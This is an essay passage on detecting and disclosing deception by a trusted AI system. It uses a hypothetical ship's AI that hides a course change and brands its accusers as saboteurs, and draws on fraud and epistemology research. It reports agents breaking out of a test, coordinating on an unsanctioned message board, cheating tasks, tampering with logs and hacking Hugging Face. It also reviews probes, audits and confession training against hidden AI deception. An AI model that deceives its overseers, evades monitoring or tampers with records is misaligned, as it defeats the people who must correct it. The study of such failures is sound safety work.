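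A fuller answer will have to wait for five more volumes, covering the period from Horizon's beginnings. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* on 8 July 2026 that they were still months from completion. His finding that employees knew of the errors is already public, but he has deferred the detailed evidence for it to those volumes. Compensation has also been slow. Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* that about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026, nearly seven years after the judgment.

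#### Comparing notes aboard the ship

This route works less well for the passengers, because comparing arrival dates would only make them more confident. They need to compare things the system told each of them separately, such as the news in their letters from home. If the system has been writing those letters for nine years, it has had to invent births, illnesses and house moves for hundreds of families, and two cousins aboard might notice that their letters from the same aunt contradict each other.

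The people on board would have to talk in person, away from the ship's microphones, because a complaint to the system's own help service would probably get the same reassurance the postmasters got. Someone would also have to collect the oddities people noticed, because a single strange letter, like a single missing £500, proves little.

### Records that are hard to rewrite

Fujitsu's error log was valuable because its staff had written it for their own use and it still existed. The ship's log is less promising, since the system that writes it can also alter it. A tamper-evident log partly solves this problem by using a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters (64 with the common function SHA-256). The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single letter produces a very different one, and nobody knows a practical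 way to find two texts that share a string.

Suppose that Monday's log entry is "course 041". A computer calculates its hash, which begins 7c2e. Tuesday's entry contains Tuesday's course and also Monday's hash, and the computer hashes both together. Wednesday's entry contains Tuesday's hash, and so on. In symbols, if *e*ₙ is the content of the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the *n*th hash is

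*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Suppose someone later changes Monday's course to 068. Monday's hash no longer begins 7c2e, so it doesn't match the copy in Tuesday's entry. Correcting that copy changes Tuesday's hash, which then doesn't match the copy in Wednesday's entry. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later entry.

A system that controls a whole log of hash-linked records can alter an old record and recompute every later hash in moments. The links therefore protect people only if somebody keeps a recent hash where the system can't reach it. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who described linked records in 1991, later helped found a company that printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*. A forger would then have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries to avoid being detected.

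A passenger on the ship could do the same job by copying 64 characters into a paper notebook every Sunday. To check the log later, the passengers would need a computer that the system doesn't control. If two of them kept notebooks, they could also catch the system showing different logs to different people.

The method can show that nobody has changed an entry since somebody copied the hash, but it can't show that the entry was true in the first place. If the system wrote a false course on the day of the turn, every later check would succeed. The chain also can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

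A hash-chained log makes a long deception harder to maintain. The system would have to stay consistent with everything it had ever written, including fuel levels, engine temperatures and repair notes from before it knew what questions people would ask. With an ordinary log, it could go back and remove an awkward detail. But someone would have had to set up the chain and start keeping the hashes before there was any reason for suspicion.

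#### Reconstructing what AI agents did

Investigators have already had to work out from records what a large group of AI agents did while nobody was watching. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Some agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

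The outsiders spent six days on the reconstruction, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Redwood Research says that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

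METR (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Axios adds that one agent set up the board and, as its computing budget ran down, passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. Recovering this detailed history took six days and did not require any agent to confess.

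However, the agents could influence the records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. A transcript that a separate program saves as the agent works is better evidence than a log that the agent can edit, so investigators need to know which they are reading.

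Having the records also did not mean that OpenAI noticed the problem right away. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, it did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, although it had their transcripts all along.

The ship's operators would be worse off than the investigators, who had help from a company that was separate from the agents and could hand over its files. The operators would have no such company. The investigators also had too much material to read by hand, so OpenAI raised its usual usage limits to let them analyse it quickly. On the ship, the only system able to read nine years of logs in a week may be the one that wrote them.

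### Finding out what the system knows

The ship's AI system must have a fairly good estimate of the ship's true position, or it couldn't steer. If the operators could get at that estimate, they wouldn't need a sextant. Christiano, whose failure story appeared earlier, explained with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu why getting at it is difficult in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). "Latent knowledge" is what a model has worked out about the world but does not report.

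"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the owners would see nothing wrong. The AI system predicts what will happen in the vault in much more detail than the camera shows, so it might represent the theft internally. The owners therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to use the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

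The owners train the reporter on cases in which they know the answer, and reward it for being right. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system has worked out about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads the owners, and the owners can't include those cases in the training because they would label them wrongly.

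More sensors don't obviously solve this. If the owners install a second camera, a reporter can learn to predict what someone with two cameras would believe. The ship's operators could use their star measurements to create a few cases in which they know the map is wrong. That would rule out a reporter that repeats the map, but not one that predicts what an operator with a sextant would conclude. The three researchers looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and did not find one. A less reliable method might still be useful in practice.

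#### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test such methods by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and it can have quirks that lead it to give bad answers high scores. The team invented 52 such quirks and wrote documents about them. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers trained a model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the quirks.

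The model began to exploit other quirks that it had only read about. This suggested it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits. The team also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams of researchers who didn't know the secret then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find it. One team's failure doesn't prove that conversation alone never works, but it is discouraging for the ship's operators, because they can talk to their system as much as they like but its training data is probably back on Earth.

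It also helped that the auditors knew there was something to find and that the model did not try to interfere with their tools. The model in the 2025 experiment had also learned its hidden behaviour largely from documents, which made it easier to expose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and had an AI investigator examine them. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Further training against confessing made models even harder to expose.

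#### Lie detectors

Auditors look for a hidden aim, while a lie detector tries to judge a single statement. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* divides detection methods into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internal state. The behavioural methods include cross-examining a model over many turns and checking whether its answers are consistent across different tasks. Operators could do both with the ship's system, though a system that keeps track of what it has told people may well pass.

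One internal method is to build a probe. Researchers record the activity inside a model while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then fit a simple formula that tells the two apart. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a model from Meta, in situations that included one where the model conceals insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of ordinary, harmless answers, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones.

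Even with such low error rates, an operator would have trouble using the probe. Suppose the ship's system makes 10,000 statements a day and ten of them are deceptive. The probe would flag nine or ten of the lies along with about a hundred honest statements. This would greatly narrow the operator's search, but any single flag would probably be a false alarm. The team concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defence.

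Probes can also fail on lies that differ from those used to build them. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) collected more than 72,000 honest and dishonest answers from four models for *Liars' Bench*. They found that existing detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie, particularly lies that nobody could have identified from the transcript alone. "We arrive in eleven years" is a lie of that kind.

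Building a probe is also difficult in practice, because the operators need correctly labeled examples of the system lying and telling the truth. They also need to read its internal activity through equipment it doesn't control. According to the survey, one of the field's major unsolved problems is that models may learn to manipulate or evade the tools used to inspect them.

#### Confessions

One way to discover a deception is to ask the system whether it has lied, and researchers have had some success in training models to answer honestly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had kept to its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted in it could lower the reward for the main answer. This was meant to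 remove the incentive for a model to hide that it had cheated.

In tests the team designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it didn't confess is higher. The team thought many of these failures to confess happened because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. The technique has not eliminated the problem. The following year, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own work.

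The training also depends on a judge who can tell an honest confession from a dishonest one. This is easy when the confession is about breaking a word count instruction, but to judge a confession about a ship's position, the judge would already need to know where the ship was. A model that learned to confess to small faults might go on to confess to large ones, but nobody has tested this on a system with years of deception to hide.

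A denial from the system should not reassure an operator much. A confession would be more useful because it would contain details to check. If the system says it fired the port thrusters for six hours on a particular day nine years ago, the operator can inspect the nozzles for wear.

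## What counts as evidence when the deceiver controls the sources?

Suppose an operator has measured the stars through a real window and found the worn thruster nozzles. He tells a passenger that the ship turned nine years ago. She hasn't seen the stars or the nozzles. Her evidence is the map on the wall, a drawer of letters from home and two thousand neighbours who expect to arrive in eleven years. She may be reasoning well even if she doesn't believe him.

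### One accusation, several answers

Before the conversation, the passenger thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the system is deceiving everyone. If it is, she thinks she had a 50 percent chance of hearing an operator say so, since the operators might never have found out or might have kept quiet. If it isn't, she puts that chance at 5 percent, since operators sometimes make mistakes or bear grudges. The accusation is ten times as likely if it is true, so by Bayes' rule she should now believe it with a probability of about 9 percent.

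Now suppose the system announced a year ago that saboteurs were aboard and would claim the ship had changed course. An accusation would then surprise her much less even if the ship were on course, so she raises her estimate of the chance of hearing a false one from 0.05 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and the same accusation from the same man raises her estimate of the chance that it is true to only about 1.2 percent.

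Measuring the stars herself would change her belief far more. She expects to find them out of place with a probability of 0.9 if the ship turned, allowing for a clumsy reading, and 0.01 if it didn't. That ratio of 90 raises her probability that the ship turned from 1 percent to about 48 percent. If she measures again with an unrelated instrument and gets the same result, the ratios multiply to 8,100 and her probability rises to about 99 percent.

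| What the passenger learns, starting from 1 percent | Probability if deceived | Probability if not | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator's accusation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% |
| The same accusation after a warning about saboteurs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Her own measurement | 0.9 | 0.01 | 48% |
| Two independent measurements | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 99% |

Two measurements count this much only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the whole 0.01 is the chance that somebody rigged the sextant to show a turn every time. A rigged sextant will give the same reading tomorrow, so repeating the measurement with it can't expose the fraud. However many readings she takes, their combined ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. That ratio would bring her to about 50 percent, so the second reading adds less than three percentage points.

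She can also combine the accusation with one measurement, which would leave her about 90 percent confident if the system never warned her and about 53 percent confident if it did. The numbers are invented. A passenger who began at one in a million would still be below 1 percent after two good measurements.

### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its source

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the reason doesn't support the belief, whether or not the belief is true. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, but you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives you a reason to think so.

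The star measurement rebuts the map. The discovery that the system can rewrite messages undercuts the letters from home, though some of them may be accurate. The system can undercut the operator with the announcement about saboteurs, without saying anything about the stars.

If an operator tells a passenger "the system has been lying to you" and she accepts it, she loses her reasons for believing the old course but gains none for believing a new one. He may still be tempted to begin with this undercutter of his own, because it applies to the map, the log and the letters all at once.

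Pollock's distinction is less sharp in terms of probability. Learning that a source lies can also be evidence about the facts if you know which way it lies. A passenger who knows that the system is trying to hide a turn can treat the map's straight line as evidence that the ship is somewhere else, but one who knows only that the system is unreliable can't. Undercutters can also undercut one another. The warning about saboteurs came from the party the saboteurs would accuse, and a passenger who notices this should restore some of the operator's lost credibility.

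### Warnings given in advance

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes how a speaker can make a claim and also warn the hearer that contrary evidence will appear later. The speaker suggests that this evidence is misleading or already taken into account, so the hearer need not change her mind when she meets it. Begby argues that a hearer who is justified in trusting someone's word is also justified in trusting that person's assessment of the evidence. The warning is part of that assessment, so she can't easily accept the claim and reject the warning. Begby calls the dishonest use of such warnings "epistemic grooming", but he thinks honest speakers can also use them to guide people through complicated evidence.

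Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, accepts that warning people that others will disagree often persuades them, but denies that it gives them a new reason to ignore the other side. If a passer-by tells you it is two o'clock but adds that other people may say it is four, you have less reason to trust the answer, because you have learned of a disagreement you didn't know about. If a professor of constitutional law warns you that some people disagree with her about a court ruling, you may reasonably discount a television pundit who does, but you would have done so without the warning because you already had good reason to trust the professor. If she warns you that other law professors disagree, she weakens her own case.

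Butzer also discusses an objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. In Kelly's example, two equally expert witnesses each plan to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. It would be absurd for the toss to settle what you believe. Begby agreed about this case, but replied that preemption works best when the hearer has reasonably trusted one witness for a long time and knows nothing about the other. The passengers seem to fit that description. Butzer answers that a hearer should lower her confidence as soon as she learns that a seemingly credible witness disagrees. The later testimony then changes little, because she has already allowed for it.

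Butzer deals only with warnings that contrary evidence exists, not with warnings that discredit whoever will present it. The announcement about saboteurs is the second kind. If the system had said that some operators would disagree about the course, it would have admitted that people who can inspect the equipment doubt the map. Instead, it called them saboteurs, which attributes to them a motive to lie.

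Still, the result depends heavily on the passenger's trust in the system, as Butzer would expect. Suppose a real saboteur would make the accusation with a probability of 0.9. A passenger who puts the overall chance of a false accusation at 0.4 must then put the chance that saboteurs are aboard at about 41 percent. If she put that chance at only 5 percent, the operator would still bring her to about 5 percent, roughly half of what he achieves without any warning.

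She should also treat the warning itself as evidence. If she thinks a deceptive system is three times as likely as an honest one to warn of saboteurs, the warning alone raises her estimate that the system is deceptive from 1 percent to about 3 percent, and the accusation then raises it to nearly 4 percent. The warning would have to be eight times as likely from a deceptive system to cancel the whole advantage that system gains by giving it. So Butzer is right that a warning should arouse some suspicion, but a discrediting warning can still leave the operator worse off.

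The CIA faced a similar problem after Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, warned that the KGB would send false defectors after him. When another officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, suspicious CIA officials confined him for more than three years. The agency eventually accepted him as genuine, though some of its officers never did. Golitsyn may well have been sincere, and the KGB did practise deception, so the suspicion wasn't foolish. But almost anything Nosenko said was compatible with his being a plant.

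### Missing information and planted distrust

Whether the operator's evidence helps depends partly on why the passengers didn't have it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people haven't heard other voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust everyone outside the group, and they must share its core beliefs, including this distrust, to belong.

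Hearing the missing facts can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because the members expected outsiders to say exactly that and now have another reason to trust whoever predicted it. Nguyen gives the example of a man who took a rifle to a pizza restaurant where, according to an online forum, a criminal ring was holding children. He found no children and surrendered. Forum members took his statement that there was no ring as evidence that he was a paid actor, and so as further confirmation that a powerful ring existed.

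Before the announcement about saboteurs, the passengers are in a bubble. The system has not mentioned the turn, but it has given nobody a reason to distrust an operator. If the passengers believe the announcement, they are much closer to being in an echo chamber.

Their neighbours' agreement shouldn't reassure them much in either case. Nguyen borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone reads many copies of the same newspaper and becomes more confident with each copy. Two thousand passengers who got their arrival date from one map are like those copies. An echo chamber can also cause the opposite mistake. If three operators measure the stars separately, the system can describe them as one conspiracy, and a passenger who believes this will count three witnesses as one.

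People in an echo chamber are not necessarily reasoning badly. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that people have to use their existing beliefs to decide whom to trust. If, as far as you can tell, a group has been wrong about everything else, its support for a new claim is a reason to doubt that claim. On the ship, the neighbours everyone regards as cranks may be the first to believe the operator, and their support could then count against him.

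Begby goes further and argues that closing ranks can be the best defence against deception. The few operators who know about the turn will need to do this, since they can't keep giving the system's statements a fair hearing. So a passenger can't identify the deceiver by checking which side tells her to distrust the other. But closing ranks is risky even for people who start with the truth. Nguyen points out that if someone picks friends because they like a certain diet, the friends' agreement about the diet is very weak confirmation.

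Nguyen suggests that people could escape by suspending all their beliefs about whom to trust and starting again, giving every source an equal hearing. This is hard, and someone inside an echo chamber has little reason to try it. Derek Black, whose father raised him as a future leader of the American neo-Nazi movement, did something like this. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

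Black could learn from the world outside the movement. If a passenger started again and considered every source aboard equally, she would find the system's account in the map, the log and the letters, and hear it from all her neighbours. She would probably believe in the old course again.

### Knowing that a source is unreliable

Knowing that the system might mislead them may not be enough to keep the passengers safe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), using a mathematical model of a person and a chatbot. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule without error. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts by assigning a 50 percent probability that they are. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

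1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, such as the result of a study and a report about one child. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With a probability called π, it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
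4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

After each reply, a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, the ratio of 60 percent to 40 percent. Once one side has twelve more claims than the other, she is more than 99 percent sure of that side. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1 and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false belief.

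With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when π was only 0.1, and in half the conversations when π was 1. A user who happens to voice a doubt receives support for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again. To check that this feedback mattered, the team also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It also misled users, but less often.

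Making the chatbot truthful helped but didn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that never lies can still choose which fact to mention. Each fact supports the false belief only 40 percent of the time, but when the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one will support it in 64 percent of rounds.

The team then simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π). She has to work out π and the truth about vaccines together. She became sure of the false belief far less often than the trusting user did, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upward, the rate fell because she could easily spot such frequent flattery. A truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than a lying one did, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

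When π was high, the informed user protected herself by discounting nearly everything the chatbot said. She discovered that it was unreliable but not whether vaccines were safe, and on average her confidence that they were safe stayed near the 50 percent she started with.

A passenger on the ship probably starts out more than 50 percent confident that it is on course. The last thing she learned from a source other than the system may be that the ship left for its original destination. She could accept everything the operator says about the system's dishonesty and still reasonably think that the ship is on course.

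The model leaves out much of real life. Its simulated users have no other source of information, and its chatbot is designed only to agree with them, whereas the ship's system always pushes toward the same false belief. The team chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, but reports that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. Real people also reason less well than the simulated users. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral, even though Brooks had repeatedly asked his for a reality check.

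### Could the disclosure be another deception?

The passenger can turn the operator's argument against him by replying that if a trusted system could deceive everyone for nine years, a trusted colleague could deceive her for an afternoon. In Ballard's story, Abel learns the supposed secret that the Station is a starship, but this is also a lie. The general worry is old. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a review of research on evidence about one's own evidence, traces forms of ancient and modern scepticism to the recognition that humans are imperfect.

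The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this worry to an extreme. After certain strokes, people deny that their left arm is paralysed and make up excuses when a doctor asks them to move it. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that everyone has a similar blind spot about some obvious fact, and that an AI system says it is 99.9 percent sure of that fact. The system's builder has inspected it and found no intention to deceive. It has claimed to be 99 percent sure on about two hundred earlier occasions, and was wrong twice. Yudkowsky asked readers to name the strangest thing they would believe if this system told them.

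The passengers think they are in roughly this position, with a reliable machine and fallible people. The system could tell them that the operator is ill and can't recognise it. But even a good record of two errors in two hundred suggests an error rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, a source's answer to a yes-or-no question should raise a one-in-a-million possibility to only about one in ten thousand.

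The record must also cover questions that a deceiving system would have answered differently. The ship's system has been right about oxygen for nine years, but a deceiving system would have been too, so this is little evidence that it is honest about the course. The operator's protests can't settle whether he is ill either, since he would protest in both cases. One reader answered Yudkowsky by describing an AI that asks its builder why he gave *it* such a blind spot. Either side can accuse the other of having a blind spot and use that to explain away any reply.

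Intelligence analysts face opponents who plant evidence. One of their checklists for detecting deception covers the manipulability of sources. Analysts ask whether the suspected deceiver could control a source, whether the source directly observed what it reports, why anyone considers it reliable and how accurate it has been. The system could have controlled the map and the letters. The neighbours never saw the ship's course. The operator saw the stars himself, but if he also relied on a gauge, the system may have altered it. A sextant reading taken through a glass window meets these tests best.

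The checklist identifies sources that someone could have manipulated, but it doesn't show that anyone did. A passenger who is suspicious enough can imagine manipulation everywhere and, like Kemmings, end up unable to believe that she has landed. If the window is really a screen, she can't discover this by looking at the stars through it, but that possibility gives her no reason to prefer the map. She only needs evidence that would be very unlikely if the operator were wrong, even if she can't rule out every deception.

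He can offer her a check that anyone can repeat. The passengers could draw lots to decide which stars to measure and who measures them, so that a dishonest operator couldn't prepare the result. They would still have to trust the star catalogue and the arithmetic. Nguyen makes a similar point about climate science, where even someone who had helped drill the Arctic cores would need experts to interpret them. The passengers can reduce this problem by using catalogues from different owners and having several people do the arithmetic separately.

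Another option is a witness who would rather the operator were wrong. Suppose the officer in charge of rations has defended the arrival date for years and will look foolish if it is false. The passenger might think there is a 0.3 probability that he would confirm the turn if it happened, and 0.01 if it didn't. His confirmation would then be 30 times as likely if the turn happened, which would raise her belief in it from 1 percent to about 23 percent. The Post Office's case suffered badly when its own witness, Godeseth, gave evidence that supported the postmasters. However, two people who quarrel in public may be working together in private, and even real rivals can make the same mistake if they both read the same false gauge.

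The operator could also make a prediction that would fail if the ship were still on its old course and that the system couldn't make come true. Predicting that the system will deny everything is useless, because an honest system would deny a false accusation too. At a tenth of the speed of light, a star five light-years off to the side would shift by about half a degree against the distant stars in six months, in a direction that depends on the ship's course. He could write down the expected shift, give copies to several passengers and let them measure it. The system can't move the star, and if it spoiled the prediction by turning the ship again, the ship would leave the course the system had lied for nine years to keep. But the passengers would have to wait six months for an answer, while eating according to a ration plan based on the old arrival date.

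## Why do people refuse to believe that they were deceived?

Suppose six months pass and the star has shifted by the amount the operator wrote down. A passenger who took the measurement herself agrees with the arithmetic but says the ship is still on course. She had good reason to doubt the operator before the measurement, but she now has strong evidence that he was right, so something other than a lack of evidence must be sustaining her belief.

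Fraud victims sometimes refuse to believe warnings from banks, police or relatives. In a romance scam, for instance, a criminal courts someone online for weeks or months and then asks for money. Investigators can roughly count refusals by seeing which victims keep paying after a warning. These victims should be easier to convince than the passengers, because they can check the warning with people and records that the scammer doesn't control.

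### Payments after a warning

Police and consumer officials in Western Australia have run Project Sunbird since 2013 to find likely scam victims before they complain. The police search financial records for people who send money to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone or Togo. Analysts then remove business payments and money that African residents send to relatives, according to WA ScamNet, the state's scam-reporting service. The agencies write to the remaining households, warning that someone there may be the target of a scam. If the payments continue, they send that person a second letter with more detail about the likely fraud. This letter comes with a fact sheet for victims, according to The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*.

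Figures in WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* show that 22 percent of people kept sending money in the three months after a first letter in 2014–15. Some of the others started again later, so 28 percent did not stop for good. After a second letter, 38 percent kept sending money in the first three months, and 50 percent did not stop for good. About one in five of those who had stopped after the second letter therefore started paying again.

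The 28 and 50 percent figures probably describe partly different groups of people, so multiplying them to conclude that about 14 percent of people ignored both letters is unreliable. In 2015, the agencies sent 842 first letters and 406 second letters, far more second letters than that calculation would predict.

Continuing to pay doesn't prove that someone disbelieved the letter, either. The ACCC, Australia's national consumer regulator, sent similar letters in other parts of the country and cautioned that some recipients might not be victims. A man with a real fiancée in Accra would rightly ignore both letters.

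Some victims also avoid the warning by hiding what they are doing. In 42 percent of the romance fraud cases reviewed by the UK's financial regulator, victims did not give the true reason for a payment when asked (FCA, *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*). If a bank believes that a payment is for building work, for example, it can't warn the customer about romance fraud.

### Trust earned by good service

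Scammers often begin by paying their victims. The Straits Times' *S’pore scam losses fall to $913m in 2025* describes a kind of job scam in which victims open an online shop on a fake website and spend their own money to fill its orders. They receive commissions at first, and then the orders grow. By the time a bank warns them, the website has paid them several times, so they may not believe the bank's accusation without proof.

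A victim who refuses to believe they were deceived may be reasoning quite well. An FCA study of investment fraud found that victims made rational decisions given the information they had, although the fraudster had shaped that information and played on common biases. The consumer group Which? found that victims often questioned the scammer or tried to check the story, but their checks weren't enough to stop them believing it.

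Scammers also teach victims in advance to distrust the people who might warn them. Mrs Tan, a Singaporean, lost S$250,000 to people who posed as government officials and persuaded her that the police could not be trusted. In Stomp's *'You feel like you will lose everything'*, she says her banks did their best to stop her, "but I was very persistent". This is a real case of evidential preemption, and it worked even though the police and the banks were free to contradict the scammers.

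The ship's system has a much better record than any fake website. For nine years it has supplied air, heat and medical advice that worked, and a passenger whose child it diagnosed correctly has reason to be grateful. If trust in the system were the only obstacle, enough independent evidence should eventually overcome it. The other causes can keep a person from accepting evidence even when she has no particular reason to distrust it.

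### The cost of admitting a loss

The 98 people who reported relationship scams to WA ScamNet in 2015 lost an average of about 50,000 Australian dollars. A victim who believes the story thinks of the money as a loan to a future husband, and to stop believing it she has to accept that the money is gone. The FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, concluded from its work on repeat victims that the deeper people are in a scam, the harder it is to get out.

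Part of this is ordinary calculation. Many scammers promise a large sum and then ask for a fee or tax to release it. Suppose a victim has already sent $50,000 and the scammer says that $1,000 more will get it all back. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that he is telling the truth, the payment has an expected return of $2,500, so she could pay even though she is 95 percent sure he is a fraud. A passenger who keeps to the old ration plan might likewise have little confidence in the map but hope it is right.

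The discomfort of having been wrong may also change what people believe. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, people find it unpleasant to have inconsistent thoughts and look for ways to remove the inconsistency. A passenger who thinks of herself as sensible, and who has spent nine years preparing her daughter for a life at the old destination, would feel dissonance on learning that the ship had turned. She could reduce it by deciding that the measurement was faulty, or by accepting the turn and telling herself that nobody could have known. The theory predicts that she will be uncomfortable, but the operator can't predict from it alone which of these she will do.

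In the best-known experiments on dissonance, people are asked to argue against their own opinion. Students might be asked to write in favour of higher tuition fees, for example. Some are told they are free to refuse, and others are simply told to write. Students who had no choice can attribute the essay to the instruction, but those who chose to write it supposedly feel more dissonance and relieve it by becoming more favourable to higher fees. A 1983 experiment of this kind found a very large effect, with about ten people in each group.

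*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students who were free to refuse to argue against their own view felt freer than students who had no choice, but the two groups' opinions afterwards were about the same. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Students who argued against their own view did become more favourable to the position they argued for than students who wrote about something neutral, by 0.26 standard deviations.

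That smaller effect fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is enough, without free choice. But the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Those who wrote against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict, as the theory predicts. Yet among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to the policy, which is not what one would expect if discomfort were driving the change. (The strongest opponents of higher fees may simply have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to move.)

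The failed replication removes much of the support for treating dissonance as a well-understood mechanism. But it doesn't show that people on the ship would feel no pressure to defend the map, because writing about tuition for five minutes is very different from preparing for the wrong planet for nine years. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed.

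### Shame

Shame is on nearly every list of reasons why fraud victims stay silent. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre in Australia names embarrassment at having been deceived among the reasons victims don't report fraud, along with uncertainty about whether a crime took place and whom to tell.

This is better evidence about what people say than about what they believe. Someone who is too ashamed to call the police has usually accepted that they were deceived. The British victims who misled their banks may also have been embarrassed, or they may have been following the scammer's instructions. An outsider may be unable to tell a person who privately knows the truth from one who rejects it.

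Some passengers who defend the map in the dining hall may no longer believe in it and may be looking for a way to say so without appearing foolish. The FINRA Foundation notes that people still inside a scam often don't see themselves as victims, so the label may not fit their experience. If an operator begins with "you have all been fooled," passengers have to accept an insult along with the evidence.

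### Attachment

In *The Psychic Mafia* (1976), the American M. Lamar Keene confessed that he had been a fraudulent medium. He had also told members of his congregation that his partner, a medium he called Raoul, was a fake, but according to Keene, some of them still believed in Raoul. He called this "true-believer syndrome", an informal term and not a medical diagnosis.

The story is weak evidence that some believers can't be reached, though people often cite it as proof. "Some" of a congregation could mean three people or half of it. Keene had made his living by deceiving these same people and was now selling a book about it. His followers also had reason to doubt him, because he was a confessed liar asking them to take his word that somebody else was lying. His account makes it plausible that belief can survive a confession, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether attachment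 is the reason.

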